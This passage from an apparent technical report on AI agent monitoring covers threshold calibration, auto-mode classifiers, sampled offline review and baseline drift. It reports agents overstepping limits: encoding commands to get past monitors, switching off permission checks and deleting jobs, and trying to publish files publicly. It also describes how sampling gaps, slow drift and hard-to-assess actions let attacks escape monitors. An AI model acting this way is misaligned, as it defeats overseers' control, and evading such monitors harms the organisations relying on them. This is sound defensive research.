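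The 10% rate is an average over all the calibration sets an organisation might have collected, but the organisation has only one. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, warn that many users with unlucky calibration sets may get systematically invalid results. With 19 episodes, the true false-alarm rate would be above 10% for 42% of possible calibration sets and above 20% for 8%.

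A certified threshold gives more protection. The organisation chooses a target rate α and a small probability δ that the true rate will exceed it. The strictest threshold a calibration set can supply is its highest score. The true rate at that threshold exceeds α only if none of the m calibration episodes belongs to the most suspicious α of harmless episodes, which happens with probability (1 − α)^m. This probability is δ or less when

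m ≥ log(δ) / log(1 − α)

For a 5% target and 95% confidence, both α and δ are 0.05, and the formula gives 59 episodes.

| Target false-alarm rate | Fewest episodes for the rate to hold on average | Fewest episodes for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.5% | 199 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

These are the smallest sets that allow any threshold at all, and a monitor whose threshold is set from one detects much less harm. Setting the threshold at the highest of 598 scores produces a false-alarm rate of about 0.17% on average, when the organisation would accept 0.5%. Under the normal curves from the running example, a monitor that detects 80% of harm at a false-alarm rate of 0.5% would detect only about 69% at 0.17%. A larger set allows a lower threshold with the same confidence. With 372 harmless cases, Gao could use the 12th-highest score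 for a 5% target.

A labelling mistake also does more damage in a small set. If one of the 59 episodes labelled harmless was harmful and scored 97, the monitor would raise no alarm for anything that scored 97 or less.

### Why many actions do not make many samples

The formula assumes independent samples, but actions from the same episode are not independent. Suppose an organisation has six harmless episodes of 100 actions each. Its 600 action scores look like enough to certify a 0.5% rate. But suppose also that in 5% of harmless episodes, an unusual tool makes the monitor give every action a high score. Six episodes would include none of these 74% of the time, and the organisation would then set its threshold without any evidence about them.

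The usual solution is to keep only the highest score from each harmless episode. The calibrated rate is then the share of harmless episodes with at least one false alarm, which is higher than the rate per action because every action in an episode can trigger one. For episodes of fifty actions, a 5% rate per episode corresponds to about 0.1% per action if the false alarms are independent.

Separate episodes can also be related. Gao treats repeated attempts at one task as a single sample because they share that task's peculiarities. In one benchmark, where agents worked in a web application for managing customers, the test data contained 2,237 scored moments from 173 runs, but the calibration data contained only 23 independent task templates with harmless runs. A 10% target required 29, so Gao set no threshold. The monitor had a false-alarm rate of zero because it could not raise alerts.

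### Tied scores

Even with a large calibration set, a monitor may never raise an alert. In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained monitors to warn when an agent was about to fail its task. Failing is different from doing harm, but setting the threshold raises the same problem. The researchers aimed for alerts on at most 10% of successful episodes. They compared their main monitor, a neural network, with simpler monitors called finite automata. An automaton moves between a limited number of states as the agent works, and each state has a single risk score. In 25 of 48 training runs, the automaton raised no alert on any test episode.

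The automaton raised no alerts because of tied scores. In a similar automaton that Huang and colleagues traced in detail, the riskiest state scored 0.882, and 36 of 301 successful calibration episodes (12%) reached it. A threshold just below 0.882 would have raised a false alarm on all 36, exceeding the 10% budget. Staying within the budget required a higher threshold, which no state's score could exceed, so the automaton could never raise an alert.

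The neural network avoided this problem because almost every episode had a different highest score. It is more likely with language models that give round numbers. If 12% of harmless episodes score exactly 85 out of 100 and none scores higher, alerting at 85 would exceed a 10% false-alarm budget, even if most harmful episodes also score 85.

Small software details can hide the problem. A rounding error originally let tied scores count as alerts in several of the 48 runs, which inflated both detection and false alarms. Gao requires a score to be strictly above the threshold, so ties can only reduce the number of alerts.

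Finer scores are the best remedy. When Huang and colleagues let the automata for coding tasks keep more states, the number of silent automata fell from 13 of 24 to one. Alerting on a random selection of the tied episodes would also use the budget, but the same behaviour would then trigger an alert on one day and not on another.

### Limiting the share of false alerts

An organisation may care less about how many harmless episodes raise an alert than about what share of its alerts are false. Statisticians call the expected share the false discovery rate. Bates and colleagues control it by applying the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to conformal p-values. The procedure ranks the p-values of n episodes from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank i at which the p-value is no more than i/n times the target rate. The monitor then alerts on the i episodes with the smallest p-values.

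The procedure needs more calibration data when harmful episodes are rarer. Suppose agents complete 2,000 episodes a day and the organisation accepts that half of its alerts will be false. If a single harmful episode stands out from the rest, its p-value must be no more than 0.5 / 2,000, or 0.00025. With m calibration episodes, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(m + 1), so this requires at least 3,999 of them. If 20 harmful episodes stand out, a p-value of 0.005 is enough, which requires only 199 calibration episodes.

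All the p-values depend on the same calibration set, so an unlucky set distorts all of them. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, call this dependence the main challenge for the method. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still works on average if the episodes are independent. But the dependence causes too many false alarms in Fisher's test, which combines many p-values to check whether a whole batch is normal. When the batch is three times the size of a large calibration set, a test designed to give 5% false alarms gives 20.5%.

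The bigger difficulty for agents is that this method counts an alert as false only if the episode came from the same distribution as the calibration set. The order from an unused supplier would therefore count as a correct discovery, even though the company wanted the agent to place it. The procedure limits false alerts about ordinary work, but not alerts about legitimate new behaviour.

### Thresholds for very low rates

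An organisation that wants one false alarm in 10,000 would need at least 9,999 calibration scores to use conformal p-values. Siffer, Fouque and colleagues (2017), in *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory*, make do with about 1,000 by extrapolating. They take the scores above a high cut-off t, usually the top 2%, and fit a curve called the generalised Pareto distribution to the amounts by which these scores exceed it. The threshold for a false-alarm rate q is then

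threshold ≈ t + (σ / γ) × ((q × n / N)^(−γ) − 1)

Here n is the number of scores and N is the number above the cut-off. The scale σ describes how far those N scores typically exceed the cut-off, and the shape γ describes how slowly very high scores become rarer.

Suppose that 20 of 1,000 scores are above a cut-off of 70, and the tail distribution fitted to them has a scale parameter of 4. If one score in 10,000 should exceed the threshold, the threshold is about 91 when the shape parameter is close to zero. When the shape parameter is 0.2, the threshold is about 108, which is above the maximum score of 100. Twenty scores are too few to tell these shapes apart, so an extrapolated threshold can look much more precise than it is.

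The method detected 86% of the attack traffic in a labelled record of network traffic, with less than 4% false positives. It assumes that the distribution of scores stays the same over time. A variant subtracts a moving average and assumes only that the distribution of deviations from that average stays the same. The variant would handle a general rise in an agent's scores, but probably not a new kind of task that makes the scores more variable.

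### How well calibrated thresholds hold on familiar work

Calibrated thresholds have worked well when the test data come from the same source as the calibration data. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, monitored language models as they wrote. A second model scored how safe or correct the text was after each step, and the monitor raised an alarm the first time this score fell below a fixed threshold. The researchers calibrated the threshold in two ways, one that controls the false-alarm rate on average and one that controls it with high probability.

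In tests on mathematical solutions and harmful conversations, both versions stayed within their false-alarm targets. The tests also included two more complex monitors, which estimate at each step how much the scores so far resemble those of a failed answer. One of these exceeded its targets of 5% and 10% when it monitored a weak mathematical model. The simple thresholds also caught wrong solutions earlier, after about half the steps.

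Detection depended on the model that supplied the scores. The monitor caught nearly all harmful outputs in one dataset using a model trained for the task, but less than 80% of the harmful conversations in another using a general safety model.

Schirmer and colleagues also show how to use known harmful examples to control the miss rate instead, but keeping it low produced many false alarms. Few organisations have enough examples from real use. Even if a monitor caught all 52 of the real actions in Anthropic's test, that would not be enough to show with 95% confidence that its miss rate was below about 5.6%.

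Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, used Learn-then-Test calibration to limit the share of harmful items among those a system allows. The method tests candidate thresholds in a fixed order, stops at the first one for which the calibration data cannot rule out an excessive risk, and uses the most permissive threshold that passed.

They compared it with two simpler rules across 282 combinations of model, dataset and risk budget. One rule treats the model's score as a true probability, and the other picks the most permissive threshold that meets the budget on the calibration data.

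| Rule | Combinations with a measurable risk | Over budget | Average excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the score as a probability | 250 | 105 (42.0%) | 7.1 percentage points |
| Meet the budget on the calibration data | 209 | 108 (51.7%) | 1.2 percentage points |
| Learn-then-Test | 153 | 12 (7.8%) | 0.1 percentage points |

A threshold chosen only to meet the risk budget on the calibration data exceeds that budget about half the time, because the true risk is about as likely to be above the measured risk as below it. Learn-then-Test adds a safety margin, but it often finds no acceptable threshold, and the system then has to block everything. It found none in 129 of the 282 combinations. At the strictest budget, 5%, it found a threshold for only 10 of the 47 pairs of model and dataset.

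Calibration can also make a system more permissive. One model allowed 69% of harmless prompts when the researchers treated its scores as probabilities, and 97% when they set the threshold with Learn-then-Test. The Learn-then-Test threshold still met the 15% risk budget.

The simple thresholds that Schirmer and colleagues tested stayed within every target, while Learn-then-Test exceeded its risk budget in 7.8% of Messoudi and Mansar's cases. This does not show that the simple thresholds are more reliable. Schirmer and colleagues report results over ten runs, which can hide individual failures, whereas Messoudi and Mansar counted every combination separately. Messoudi and Mansar also accepted a 10% chance of certifying an excessive risk, so some failures were expected.

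The share of harmful items among those allowed is also a poor target for most agents. About half the items in Messoudi and Mansar's datasets were harmful or otherwise needed to be caught, but in the running example only 0.02% of actions are harmful, so a monitor that allowed everything would easily meet a 5% budget. To certify a share of at most 0.01% with 95% confidence, people would have to check about 30,000 allowed actions and find no harm in any of them.

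The main monitor in Huang and colleagues' study provides the best evidence about agents doing familiar work. With a false-alarm budget of 10%, its average false-alarm rate was between about 7% and 13%, depending on the benchmark and on how far ahead it tried to predict failure. On customer-service tasks, the rate exceeded 10% in every training run, but the runs shared one calibration set and one test set, so a single unlucky split could explain all of these high rates. Every task in the test data also appeared in the training data, and the researchers note that they have not measured performance on unseen tasks.

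### What novelty breaks

All of these guarantees assume that future harmless episodes come from the same distribution as the calibration set. This assumption allows some novelty. If 10% of the calibration episodes used tools missing from the monitor's baseline, and 10% of future episodes use other new tools that raise scores by a similar amount, the threshold already accounts for them. The guarantees fail when novel work becomes more common or starts to affect scores differently.

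For example, a threshold might give false alarms on 5% of familiar episodes and 50% of a new kind. If the new kind grows from 10% to 30% of harmless work, the overall false-alarm rate rises from 9.5% to 18.5%. The organisation could not foresee this rise from the original calibration data.

Gao found an increase of this size when testing the monitors that predict whether an agent will obey planted instructions. Each case consisted of up to ten attempts at the same task, and a case counted as a false alarm if any harmless attempt raised an alert. Gao calibrated the thresholds on 100 cases, then tested them on different user tasks. Thresholds meant to cause false alarms in at most 10% of cases caused them in 18.7% for one monitor (14 of 75) and 20.0% for two others (15 of 75). If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, 14 or more false alarms would have occurred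 less than 0.2% of the time.

The test does not show which feature of the new tasks raised the scores. It also used only one small language model and one type of attack. But it resembles deployment more closely than a test on familiar data does, because users will often give an agent tasks that the calibration set did not contain.

A monitor can also meet its overall target for false alarms while concentrating them on one kind of work. At the 5% setting, one of Gao's monitors raised false alarms on two of 75 harmless cases, or 2.7%. Both were among the 14 cases involving the messaging service Slack, a rate of 14%. Similarly, if 10% of episodes are novel, an organisation could meet a 5% target with a false-alarm rate of 2% on familiar episodes and 32% on novel ones. Most false alarms would then interrupt agents while they were improvising.

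The monitor that detected none of the 38 cases of obedience at its 5% setting, despite an area of 0.922 under its curve, had a different problem. It raised no false alarms in that test either. With 100 calibration cases, the certified threshold was the second-highest harmless score, and none of the obedient attempts scored above it. More calibration data could have lowered the threshold somewhat, but even at the 10% setting, which used the fifth-highest score, the monitor detected only four of the 38.

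Monitors did better in two of Gao's other tests, where they predicted whether a request was high-stakes and whether a model would refuse it. At the 5% setting, the best monitors detected 64% of high-stakes requests and 72% of refusals, and their false-alarm rates stayed within the limit. For the refusal test, Gao also trained a monitor to perform well at low false-alarm rates. The area under its curve fell slightly, but at the 10% setting it detected more refusals with fewer false alarms. The same approach failed at the 5% setting, where detection fell from 72% to 57%.

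Novelty can also lower the score of a harmful episode, such as a new kind of attack, and a guarantee about false alarms does not protect against that.

### What an organisation can repair

Reweighting helps when familiar kinds of work become more or less common. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 calibration episodes are database migrations, but migrations now make up 10% of the agents' work. The organisation can count each migration ten times and each other episode about 0.91 times, then set the threshold on the weighted scores. But ten episodes then carry a tenth of the total weight. By a standard measure of effective sample size, the 1,000 episodes are equivalent to only about 550 equally weighted ones, fewer than the 598 needed to certify a 0.5% rate. Reweighting cannot help with kinds of work that are missing from the calibration set, because there are no episodes to reweight.

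Setting a separate threshold for each type of task prevents one type from receiving most of the false alarms. Each type then needs its own calibration set, so certifying a 5% false-alarm rate for ten types takes at least 590 episodes instead of 59. If each threshold has 95% confidence and the sets are independent, all ten will stay within the 5% rate only about 60% of the time. Being 95% confident in all ten together takes at least 104 episodes per type.

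The monitor also has to identify the type of task before it chooses a threshold. If the agent labels its own task, an attacker who controls the agent can pick the type with the most permissive threshold. A type that nobody has seen has no threshold.

Recalibration can correct the threshold after a change, once there are enough new harmless episodes. Messoudi and Mansar recommend doing it periodically if the data may shift. A new tool that agents use a hundred times a day will produce 59 episodes by the afternoon, though someone still has to confirm that they are harmless. A task that comes up once a week will take more than a year to produce that many. Until then, the old threshold applies to work it was not calibrated for. Frequent recalibration also risks making gradual changes in harmful behaviour part of what the monitor treats as normal.

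The remaining option is abstention, or not relying on the monitor's score when an episode is too different from the calibration set. This avoids a false guarantee, but the organisation still has to decide what happens to the episode. Blocking it would keep the agent from improvising, while allowing it would leave the least familiar work unmonitored. Sending it to a person is safer but takes a lot of reviewers' time. If 10% of 2,000 daily episodes are too unfamiliar to score, reviewers will receive 200 a day, or about 17 hours of work at five minutes each.

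Abstention also requires a rule, with its own threshold, for deciding which episodes are too different from those already seen. If the rule compares only the tools an agent uses, for example, it will treat deleting customer records as familiar work whenever the agent does it with a familiar tool.

An organisation can make abstention less disruptive by letting the agent continue with fewer permissions. The agent could read files, draft the supplier order and make reversible changes, while payments and deletions wait for approval. Reviewers would then examine only the few steps that could cause lasting damage, instead of the whole episode.

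## Filtering and ranking alerts before a person reviews them

An organisation can pass actions that score above the threshold to a slower, more careful check before a person reviews them. It can then rank the remaining alerts so that reviewers spend their time where it is most useful.

### Why a second check can beat a better threshold

Moving a threshold trades misses for false alarms, because the scores stay the same. A second check can improve this tradeoff if it adds evidence that the scores left out, for example by reasoning at length about the action or looking up which files it would affect. A check that used only the same score would be equivalent to raising the threshold.

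Claude Code's auto mode, which checks an agent's actions before they run, combines a fast filter with a reasoning stage. In tests that Anthropic published in March 2026, the filter flagged 93.4% of harmful actions and 8.5% of harmless ones, so a flag multiplies the odds that an action is harmful by about 11. In the running example, the odds rise from 1 to 4,999 to about 1 to 455. The reasoning stage then checked the flagged actions and kept the flag on about 89% of the harmful ones and 5% of the harmless ones, which multiplies the odds by another 19, to about 1 to 24.

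Anthropic could instead have set the filter to flag fewer actions. Under the normal curves used earlier, a filter with these error rates would detect only about 59% of harmful actions when adjusted to a false-alarm rate of 0.4%. The two stages together detected 83% at the same false-alarm rate.

Careful checks use more resources, but they only have to cover what the filter flags. If all 100,000 daily actions in the running example went through the filter, about 8,500 would reach the reasoning stage. The reasoning stage cannot catch a problem in an action the filter did not flag, so the filter has to err towards flagging too much.

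### How auto mode decides

Most actions never reach the filter, because fixed rules allow them. The agent may read and search files, since this changes nothing. It may also edit files inside the project, because the developer can review those edits through version control. Users' "always allow" rules apply if they are narrow, such as a rule that permits a code formatter. Auto mode ignores rules broad enough to let any code run, such as one that allows every Python command, since they would exempt the most dangerous commands from the check.

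Everything else goes to the filter, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project. The filter is a language model that answers only yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, it reviews the same material again and must reason carefully before deciding.

The model compares the action with more than 20 block rules, then with a short list of exceptions, and finally with what the user has authorised. The block rules cover actions such as irreversibly destroying data, sending it outside the organisation, switching off logging and skipping safeguards on shared systems. The decision depends on the action's consequences and whether it was authorised, not on how often the agent has done it before. The model must also judge an action by its real effect, so if an agent writes a script and then runs it, the model evaluates the script's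 contents.

Anthropic shows the reviewing model only the user's messages and the agent's actions, and withholds the agent's explanations and the results its tools return. This makes the model less likely to be swayed by a persuasive agent or a malicious web page. In tests, adding the withheld material made the model worse at catching unauthorised actions. Withholding the user's messages as well led to the fewest misses, but the model then blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

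Because of the restriction, if an agent cancels a job whose number the user never mentioned, the model cannot distinguish a number the agent looked up from one it invented.

### What the reasoning stage gains and loses

Anthropic tested auto mode on ordinary actions by its employees' agents, on "overeager" actions that were meant to help but went beyond what the user had authorised, and on synthetic attempts to leak data.

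| | False alarms on 10,000 ordinary actions | Misses on 52 real overeager actions | Misses on 1,000 synthetic leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter and reasoning stage | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage removed about 810 of the 850 false alarms. It also cleared some harmful actions that the filter had flagged, which raised the miss rate on overeager actions from 6.6% to 17%. The test included only 52 overeager actions, so the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic took these actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or a later check had flagged it, so the test leaves out any harm that nobody noticed.

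In the running example, the reasoning stage is worth having if a false alarm costs more than about $2.60. Each day, it would avoid about 8,100 false alarms but let through about two more harmful actions, a loss of about $21,000 at $10,000 each.

### Misread consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier misread the user's consent because it found something that looked like approval and did not check whether it covered the action. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes. The agent then tried to overwrite the project's history on the server, and the classifier treated the request as permission. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the instructions, but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

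This kind of error matters especially for novel actions, which instructions rarely mention. To judge the order from an unfamiliar supplier, the classifier has to apply general statements about stock and budgets, and it can interpret them too broadly or too narrowly.

Auto mode's instructions lean towards allowing too little. They treat everything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and one rule blocks sending data to a service the user never named. Auto mode would probably block the supplier order under these rules. It does not treat an action as suspicious because it is rare, but it is still more likely to refuse unforeseen actions because nobody has mentioned them.

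Organisations can reduce this risk by telling the classifier which outside services they trust and by adding exceptions to the block rules. These steps help with a supplier the organisation already knows, but less with one the agent discovers during the outage. Anthropic's test results do not include separate error rates for novel actions.

### Letting the agent try another way

When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer path instead of working around the block. Anthropic says a false alarm then leads to a single retry. If every false alarm ended the task, a false alarm rate of 0.4% per action would stop 55% of harmless 200-action tasks, assuming independent errors. With retries, the same task has 0.8 false alarms on average and can usually continue.

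Suppose that a retry costs $0.20, and that 5% of false alarms leave the agent stuck and in need of a person, at the $10 assumed earlier. The average false alarm then costs $0.70. Because that is below $2.60, dropping the reasoning stage and blocking everything the filter flags would be cheaper, but only while retries are infrequent. At a false-alarm rate of 8.5%, a session would reach auto mode's limit of 20 blocks after about 235 checked actions and return to manual approval. At 0.4%, that would take about 5,000 actions.

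Retries also give a harmful agent more chances. If each of three harmful attempts has an independent 17% chance of getting through, at least one succeeds 43% of the time. The instruction to respect the block may restrain an overeager agent, but it protects less well against one following an attacker's instructions.

Finding another way is also hardest in unforeseen situations, because agents often improvise after the usual method has failed. Anthropic describes an incident in which an agent could not upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode correctly refused, then asked the user what to do next. If it had refused the supplier order in the same way, the agent might have had no third option.

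Counting refusals does not show how many were justified. About 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a refusal, which Anthropic presents as evidence that auto mode is effective without slowing legitimate tasks. But at a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per action, about 10% of sessions with 26 checked actions each would include a refusal even if no agent had done anything wrong.

### Hardening with better information

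Anthropic later reduced auto mode's misses by giving the classifier more facts about each action. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared a set of the successful attacks with Anthropic. The classifier now checks whether the destination of a code upload is public, private or trusted. It also receives a summary of any unsaved changes before a command that could discard them.

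Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

The 7% does not apply to ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses. Anthropic also did not publish the false-alarm rate after the changes, so part of the improvement may come from the classifier flagging more actions overall, including harmless ones. Still, this kind of information should help with unfamiliar actions, because a classifier can look up whether a website is public even if no agent has used it before.

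Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to hijack Claude models running in auto mode with planted instructions, and none succeeded. This test provides less evidence about auto mode, because fewer than one attempt in 1,000 succeeded against the latest models without these safeguards. Most of the protection therefore came from the models themselves.

### Reviewing finished work at scale

Companies also filter records of work that agents have already finished. OpenAI monitors 99.9% of its internal coding agents' activity. When the company described the system in 2026, the main monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, then one of its most powerful models. It read everything the agent had seen, done and written, including its reasoning. More serious cases went to a human reviewer within 30 minutes. The monitor had caught agents encoding commands to get past monitors and trying to upload files to the public internet,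 but OpenAI had found no sabotage.

A model that monitors copies of itself may overlook the same things they do, or hide their misbehavior. OpenAI partly addresses this by having several monitors, including older models, read each record.

Anthropic reads only samples of some kinds of internal activity. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes the system in an appendix. A commentary on the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), lists these sampling rates:

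| Internal activity | Share that a monitor reads |
|---|---|
| Outputs with extended reasoning from common agent software | All |
| Other outputs with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | 5% |
| Consequential actions by common coding agents | 25% |
| Other activity with signs of tool use | 0.2% |
| Everything else | 0.02%, inconsistently |

Sampling works for behaviour that agents repeat. At a sampling rate of 25%, the monitor has a 58% chance of reading at least one of three separate instances. At 0.2%, it takes about 350 instances to reach a 50% chance, so the monitor will almost certainly never read a disastrous action that happens only once. According to the commentary, the security incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all occurred in activity sampled at 0.2%.

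Some activity was not monitored at all. One employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster that the offline monitors did not cover. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Staff learned of the problem from the missing jobs, not from an alert. Anthropic believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. On 31 August, Anthropic announced it had extended offline monitoring to most other internal uses of its most advanced agents.

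After a further stage of filtering, about 50 records a week reach Anthropic's human reviewers. At ten minutes each, they take about eight hours to review, so reviewers should not be overloaded. Harm is more likely to be missed because a record never reaches a reviewer than because a tired reviewer dismisses it.

Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts depended even more on filtering. A model gave 9.2 million of them a second reading. One person spending five minutes on each of those would have needed almost 400 working years.

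Filtering can exclude an incident before any monitor scores it, as happened in an earlier search. Anthropic had first examined about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. Its selection method missed a set of transcripts in which models also had internet access. One of these contained the fourth break-in, which no change to the threshold could have found because the transcript was never scored.

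The larger search found all four known incidents again. This is reassuring, but it is weak evidence that the search missed little else, because a search with a miss rate as high as about 50% could still find all four. Anthropic also already knew what these incidents looked like when it designed the search.

### Measuring the whole pipeline

GovAI criticises companies for reporting how well their monitors work without reporting how well the whole process does. Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but a later filter can discard a flagged attack before anyone reads it. Reviewers can also dismiss one that reaches them. The detection rate for the whole pipeline is a product:

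detection = share monitored × share flagged × share that survives filtering × share that reviewers escalate

Each share after the first is a share of the attacks left after the previous step. Suppose a company monitors 25% of its agents' activity, and its monitor flags 90% of the attacks in that activity. If 80% of the flagged attacks survive filtering and reviewers escalate 70% of those that reach them, the company detects 12.6% of all attacks, though it could truthfully advertise a monitor that catches 90%.

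GovAI therefore asks companies to publish the share of activity they monitor for each type of use, the share of synthetic attacks that reach a human reviewer, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and the delay between an attack and its detection. The escalation rate matters most for alert fatigue, because it is the only one of these shares that would fall if reviewers became less careful. Companies could measure it by planting test alerts.

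The evaluation organisation METR also had doubts about Anthropic's monitoring. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through unintended goals or behaviour. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models had limited abilities, not because of Anthropic's safeguards. They were not confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence implied.

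The review was relatively lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so METR did not test the monitors as part of the review. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. Earlier in the year, a METR employee had tested the monitoring system directly for three weeks. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the employee found several new vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has fixed some of them.

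### Ranking alerts by risk

Filters remove some alerts before a person sees them, but reviewers may still receive more than they can read. Security teams often start with alerts from the detection rules rated most severe. Under risk-based alerting, they also consider what else has happened on the same computer or account. A crashing document reader, a new user account and a large outgoing transfer may each be harmless, but together they suggest a break-in.

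Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, tested five signals on eight sets of labelled alerts:

- the severity level of the rule
- how many alerts occurred close together
- how many different rules they triggered
- how rare that type of alert was
- how irregular its timing was

They combined the signals into a weighted average and tested it on each set using weights derived from the other seven.

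The combined ranking had an average area under the curve of 0.92, compared with 0.72 for severity alone. In one set, 44 of 9,186 alerts came from an attack. The top 10% of the combined ranking contained 43 of the 44, while the top 10% by severity would have contained about 29. About 95% of the alerts in the combined ranking's top 10% were still false.

The number of different rules triggered within an hour was the best single signal, with an average area of 0.87. Rarity averaged between 0.31 and 0.48, depending on the time window in which the researchers counted alerts, and was not significantly better than the 0.5 expected by chance (p = 0.63).

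Results varied widely around the average. Two of the sets came from the same simulated company and the same attack, but from different detection tools. With alerts counted over a day, rarity scored 0.99 with one tool and 0.07 with the other. The attack caused only 0.5% of the first tool's alerts but a third of the second's, so its alerts were not rare in the second set. Attacks on agents are more likely to resemble the first case, so rarity may still be a useful signal, but these results show that ranking by rarity can put the real attack at the bottom of the queue.

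Variety may also work less well for agents, because an agent that tries five unfamiliar ways to repair a service could trigger five different rules in an hour without doing anything wrong. Only one of the eight sets recorded real employees' and customers' ordinary activity, and none involved an AI agent. Uetz and colleagues did not study people, so their results show that ranking can move false alerts down the queue but not that it reduces fatigue.

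The ranking is better suited to later review than to blocking. It works best when it counts alerts both before and after the one being scored, which can mean waiting half an hour. When it used only earlier alerts, the average area fell from 0.92 to 0.75, barely better than severity alone. Attackers could also lower their scores by leaving long gaps between steps, although a single step often triggers several rules at once.

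### Sending reviews where they can change the outcome

The riskiest alert is not always the one most worth reviewing. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, propose ranking items by

review value = risk × repairability × impact / cost

Repairability here means how readily a reviewer could correct the problem. One test used 720 answers to questions about financial documents and scientific claims. Half the answers were wrong, and there was enough reviewing time for 144. Ranking by risk and ranking by review value both filled almost the entire queue with wrong answers, but the available evidence allowed a definite correction for about 43 of those chosen by risk and 102 of those chosen by review value. Ranking by risk left 88% of all the wrong answers uncorrected, compared with 72% for ranking by review value.

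The test involved no human reviewers and no agents. It used fixed rules to decide which errors were correctable, and the errors that counted were closely related to the types the ranking favoured. Ranking by review value also left more of the severe errors unreviewed, because many of them were hard to correct. This ranking never selected answers that overstated the scope of their evidence.

The principle fits agents well because a review can stop a pending action but cannot undo permanent damage. The table compares three invented alerts. Value per minute is the probability of harm, times the loss a correct decision would prevent, times the chance that the reviewer decides correctly, divided by the minutes the review takes.

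| Alert | Probability of harm | Loss a review could still prevent | Chance of a correct decision | Minutes needed | Value per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished deletion, no backup | 60% | $0 | 90% | 5 | $0 |
| Pending use of an unfamiliar tool | 10% | $10,000 | 20% | 20 | $10 |
| Pending payment to a changed account | 5% | $10,000 | 80% | 5 | $80 |

Ranking by risk puts the deletion first and the payment last, while ranking by value reverses the order. Reviewing the deletion has no value only if the agent will not repeat it. If the agent is still running and could delete another $10,000 worth of records, the deletion alert becomes the most valuable of the three to review.

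As the unfamiliar tool shows, this approach tends to rank novel actions low, even when a mistake would be expensive, because they are slow to check and hard to judge. Reviewers might never reach them on a busy day, and an attacker could exploit this by making an action hard to assess. An organisation can reserve some reviewing time for such alerts, or give reviewers better information about them. In the example, explaining what the tool does might raise the chance of a correct decision from 20% to 60% and halve the time needed, which would increase the value of the review from $10 to $60 a minute.

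## Slow drift in baselines and alert rules

Agents and their work change over months of use, so an organisation has to decide how much a monitor's baseline should change with them. With a fixed baseline, the monitor keeps raising alerts for every legitimate new practice as long as the practice lasts. Updating the baseline from recent behaviour stops these alerts, but it can also lead the monitor to classify harmful behaviour as normal.

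*Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) tested both kinds on five simulated agents, each a language model with a memory of questions and answers. The agents asked each other questions from a set of 50, ten of which had correct answers that changed over time. Agents that kept their first answers fell to about 20% accuracy on those ten, no better than chance, so agents had to keep learning to be useful.

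The researchers monitored the group with a control chart, which raises an alarm when a measurement lies too many standard deviations from its average. The chart raised repeated alarms as the agents learned when its limits were kept fixed after an early period, but rarely raised one when the researchers recalculated the limits from the latest 200 observations. However, a chart with recalculated limits also adapts to harmful changes if they are slow enough, and an adversary can exploit this.

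Helm and colleagues prove that adaptive charts have this weakness and conjecture that the same trade-off applies to every monitor. Their proof assumes that ordinary behaviour is stable, but it was not stable even in their simulation. The conjecture is most plausible for monitors that track only behaviour, because an approved change and an unapproved one can look identical. A monitor can distinguish them with outside information, such as a record of when the company gave its agents a new tool.

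### Changes in the task, the agent, the monitor and the reviewers

When the number of alerts rises or falls, an organisation can look for the cause by repeating one part of the process while holding the others fixed.

| What changed | Example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The task | Coding agents start to do database work | Compare the mix of tasks in old and new logs |
| The agent | A model update makes the agent write more scripts | Give the new version a fixed set of old tasks |
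| The monitor | A new scoring model gives lower scores | Rescore a fixed set of old episodes |
| The reviewers | People approve actions they used to escalate | Mix in old alerts whose correct answers are known |

The right response depends on the cause of the drift. New tasks may justify a new baseline, while a new scoring model calls for a new threshold. An adaptive baseline adjusts to all four changes without distinguishing them.

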